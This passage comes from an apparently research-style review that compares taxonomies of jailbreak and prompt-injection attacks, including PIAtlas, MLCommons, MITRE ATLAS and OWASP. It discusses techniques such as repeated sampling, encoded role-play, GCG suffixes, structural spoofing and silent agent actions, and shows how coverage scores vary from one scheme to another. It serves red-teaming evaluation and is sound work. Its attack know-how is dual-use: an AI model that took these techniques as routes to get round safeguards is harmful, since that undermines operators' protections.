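Repeating a request involves no transformation $\mathcal{T}$, or one that does nothing. Xu and colleagues include Best-of-N, but they group it with attacks that shuffle or edit text because it makes random changes to each copy. Repeated sampling without those changes would not fit any of their types. MLCommons also leaves out repeated requests because they involve no transformation.

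Hong's scheme comes closer to covering resent requests, with a category for decoding and sampling exploits. However, Hong and colleagues define these exploits as manipulating generation settings, token rankings or probabilities, and someone who resends a request at the default temperature manipulates none of these. Iyer's taxonomy also has leaves for decoding manipulation and includes sampling among its search methods. But the audit's table classifies a search method by the text it finds, which here is just the plain request.

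PIAtlas and Giarrusso's scheme both have a label for the plain request, but the label is the same whether the attacker sends the request once or 1,000 times. This can be more misleading than having no label, because a table will show the plain request as tested even if the tester sent it only once.

Some of these researchers treat randomness as a matter of measurement rather than as a category of attack. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding the text with the highest probability of success, and Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure whether an attack works consistently across runs. Leaving randomness to measurement is reasonable, provided the benchmark reports how many responses it drew. If it reports only which categories it covers, neither the taxonomy nor the benchmark's results account for repeated requests.

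### Testing the categories by experiment

*JailbreakRadar*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025, built its taxonomy from 17 existing attacks and tested them on nine models and against eight defences. Heuristic-based attacks could reach high success rates, but the defences stopped them easily. This suggests that testers can use an attack's category to predict how it will behave against a defence.

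With 17 attacks in six categories, the average category has fewer than three attacks, so one strong attack can determine a category's result. Suppose a category contains three attacks that succeed 80%, 40% and 30% of the time. Its average is 50%, which is higher than another category's average of 45%. Without the strongest attack, its average would be 35%, and it would rank below the other category.

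Hong and colleagues saw this happen when they tested 20 attacks on 11 models. Excluding a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another, so published success rates for a category are results for the few attacks chosen to represent it. They also found that a low success rate can mean the model failed to carry out the transformed request, which supports one of MLCommons's explanations for its low rates on encodings.

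Experiments like these can show whether a category is useful, but not whether the list of categories is complete. A taxonomy built from 17 attacks can include a family only if at least one of the 17 belongs to it.

### Do 44 schemes fit into six classes?

The PIAtlas paper makes the broadest comparison of taxonomies so far. Damianakis and Psounis read every taxonomy, standard and labelling scheme for prompt attacks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026. They took all 1,488 categories from 44 of these and were able to sort every category into one of six classes. They found that 779 categories (52%) concern how the attack text is built, and the other 709 (48%) concern something else, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery or the search method.

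The near-even split is useful to know because a benchmark that covers every category of a typical scheme may have covered a mixture of techniques, goals and channels, and its score won't show which of these it tested well. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the paper's main table have a category that names structural spoofing, although three-quarters of the competition templates used it. A tester who relied on one of the other 21 could easily leave it out.

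The claim that no seventh class is needed has weaker support. Damianakis and Psounis did the mapping themselves, onto classes they had designed. They rightly call the result "evidence, not proof", but the test is even more lenient than that caveat suggests.

The main problem with the PIAtlas comparison is that a category can match none of the six classes without counting against the taxonomy. The comparison can treat such a category as not about construction and add it to the 709 it sets aside. This decision is partly circular, because PIAtlas defines construction as the six parts of the text that the classes cover. But the comparison also has to state which other aspect of the attack the category describes, and a reader can dispute that. For example, a study of practitioners by Inie, Stray and Derczynski lists one form of repetition, "regenerate response", as a red-teaming technique, and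 the comparison sets it aside as a search method.

Some of the matches are also loose. One competition strategy, ordering an agent to act silently, is matched to forced output format as the "closest match". Other categories map to three or four classes joined by "or". These loose matches are the most likely places to find a missing class, so outsiders should check them first.

The 779 categories are also not independent tests, because later schemes often borrow from earlier ones. Attack Atlas, for example, takes its 40 kinds of persuasion from a scheme by Zeng and colleagues that is also among the 44. Damianakis and Psounis drew on the published literature to design their classes, so many of these categories may have influenced the classes they later seemed to confirm. Even if all 779 were independent and correctly mapped, finding none that needed a new class would still be consistent with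 up to about 0.4% of such categories needing one.

Broad classes pass this kind of test easily. A taxonomy with just two classes, one for changes to the wording of the request and one for text added around it, would probably cover all 779 categories too, but it would be nearly useless. The comparison therefore can't show that six classes are better than two or ten.

Researchers could test the taxonomy more fairly by freezing its definitions and asking people outside the project to classify attack texts that appeared afterwards. The labellers would work independently and could answer "none of these". The results would show how often the taxonomy fails and how often labellers agree when applying it.

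### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

Three widely used security lists, from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, organise attacks in other ways. NIST is the US government's standards institute. MITRE is a non-profit research organisation that maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The table follows the summaries by Damianakis and Psounis.

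| List and edition | Organised by | Where the encoded role-play goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 | The attacker's objective and the access it requires | Role-play and special encoding |
| MITRE ATLAS, August 2026 | The attacker's tactic, then the technique | LLM jailbreak and LLM prompt obfuscation |
| OWASP prompt injection entry, August 2026 | Delivery, how the attack spreads, and encoding | Direct input with obfuscation |

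OWASP's entry has no category for the role-play half of the attack. ATLAS mentions role-play only as an example in its description of jailbreaking, so a test set could cover jailbreaking without any role-play. In their published summaries, none of the three taxonomies has a category for repeating a plain request.

The lists cover subjects that the research taxonomies leave out. NIST lists increased computation as an attack objective, and ATLAS includes a technique for using up an agent's resources. Iyer and colleagues found this kind of attack missing from six benchmarks. OWASP separates five delivery routes: direct input, retrieved content, tool output, the connection to a tool, and persistent memory. PIAtlas leaves delivery out of its classes, so a tester could combine the two in a table of 30 cells, with PIAtlas's classes as rows and OWASP's routes as columns.

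OWASP and ATLAS also classify jailbreaks differently. OWASP describes a jailbreak as a prompt injection aimed at safety violations, whereas ATLAS has separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Pillar Security complains that both organisations put jailbreaking under prompt injection, a criticism that fits OWASP better than the current ATLAS.

NIST and OWASP revise their lists in editions, so a new attack may not be listed until the next edition. NIST's report is now about a year and a half old. OWASP published editions of its top ten in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and ranked prompt injection first each time. It has also published separate documents on agents, including a guide to threats, to which it added two threats between February and December 2025.

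MITRE publishes dated releases of its data and can add material quickly. It created a case study of an attack on the OpenClaw agent three days after the incident in February 2026, and revised it in April. But its case study of the August 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant dates from November 2025, almost 15 months later. These dates show only how fast MITRE records incidents, because a new case study doesn't necessarily add a new technique to the list.

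A tester who reports coverage of any of these lists should name the edition, because "covers the OWASP top ten" could refer to three different lists.

### Which differences change a coverage score

All the schemes in the first table describe attack methods separately from the harmful subject of the request. All except Dong's also separate disguised text, such as encodings, from role-play or persuasion. A test set with no encodings or no role-play will therefore show a gap under almost any of them.

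Differences in naming don't affect the coverage score. If one scheme calls a GCG suffix obfuscation and another calls it perturbation, the suffix still fills one category in each. The number of categories and the labelling rule do affect the score. The next table shows the coverage of a test set containing only the three example attacks.

| Scheme and what it counts | Exercised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
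| Sampling, perturbation and prompt families | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| PIAtlas classes | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues' families | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Xu and colleagues' types | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| MLCommons categories | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Hong and colleagues' subcategories | 5 of 22 | 23% |
| Iyer and colleagues' cells | 1 or 2 of 24 | 4% or 8% |

Coverage scores for the same three attacks range from 4% to 100% across the taxonomies. The audit's score doubles if a labeller classifies the encoded role-play as persuasion instead of obfuscation, because the optimised string already fills the obfuscation cell. PIAtlas gives a higher score than MLCommons partly because it has fewer categories and partly because one prompt can fill several of them.

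A taxonomy's scope also affects measured coverage. Four of Hong's 22 subcategories involve modifying the model, such as by retraining it to remove its safeguards or planting a backdoor. A test of inference-time attacks need not cover these, and excluding them raises the same test set's coverage from 23% to 28%.

Removing the repeated request from the test set would lower the score in the first row from 100% to 67%, but it wouldn't change any of the others.
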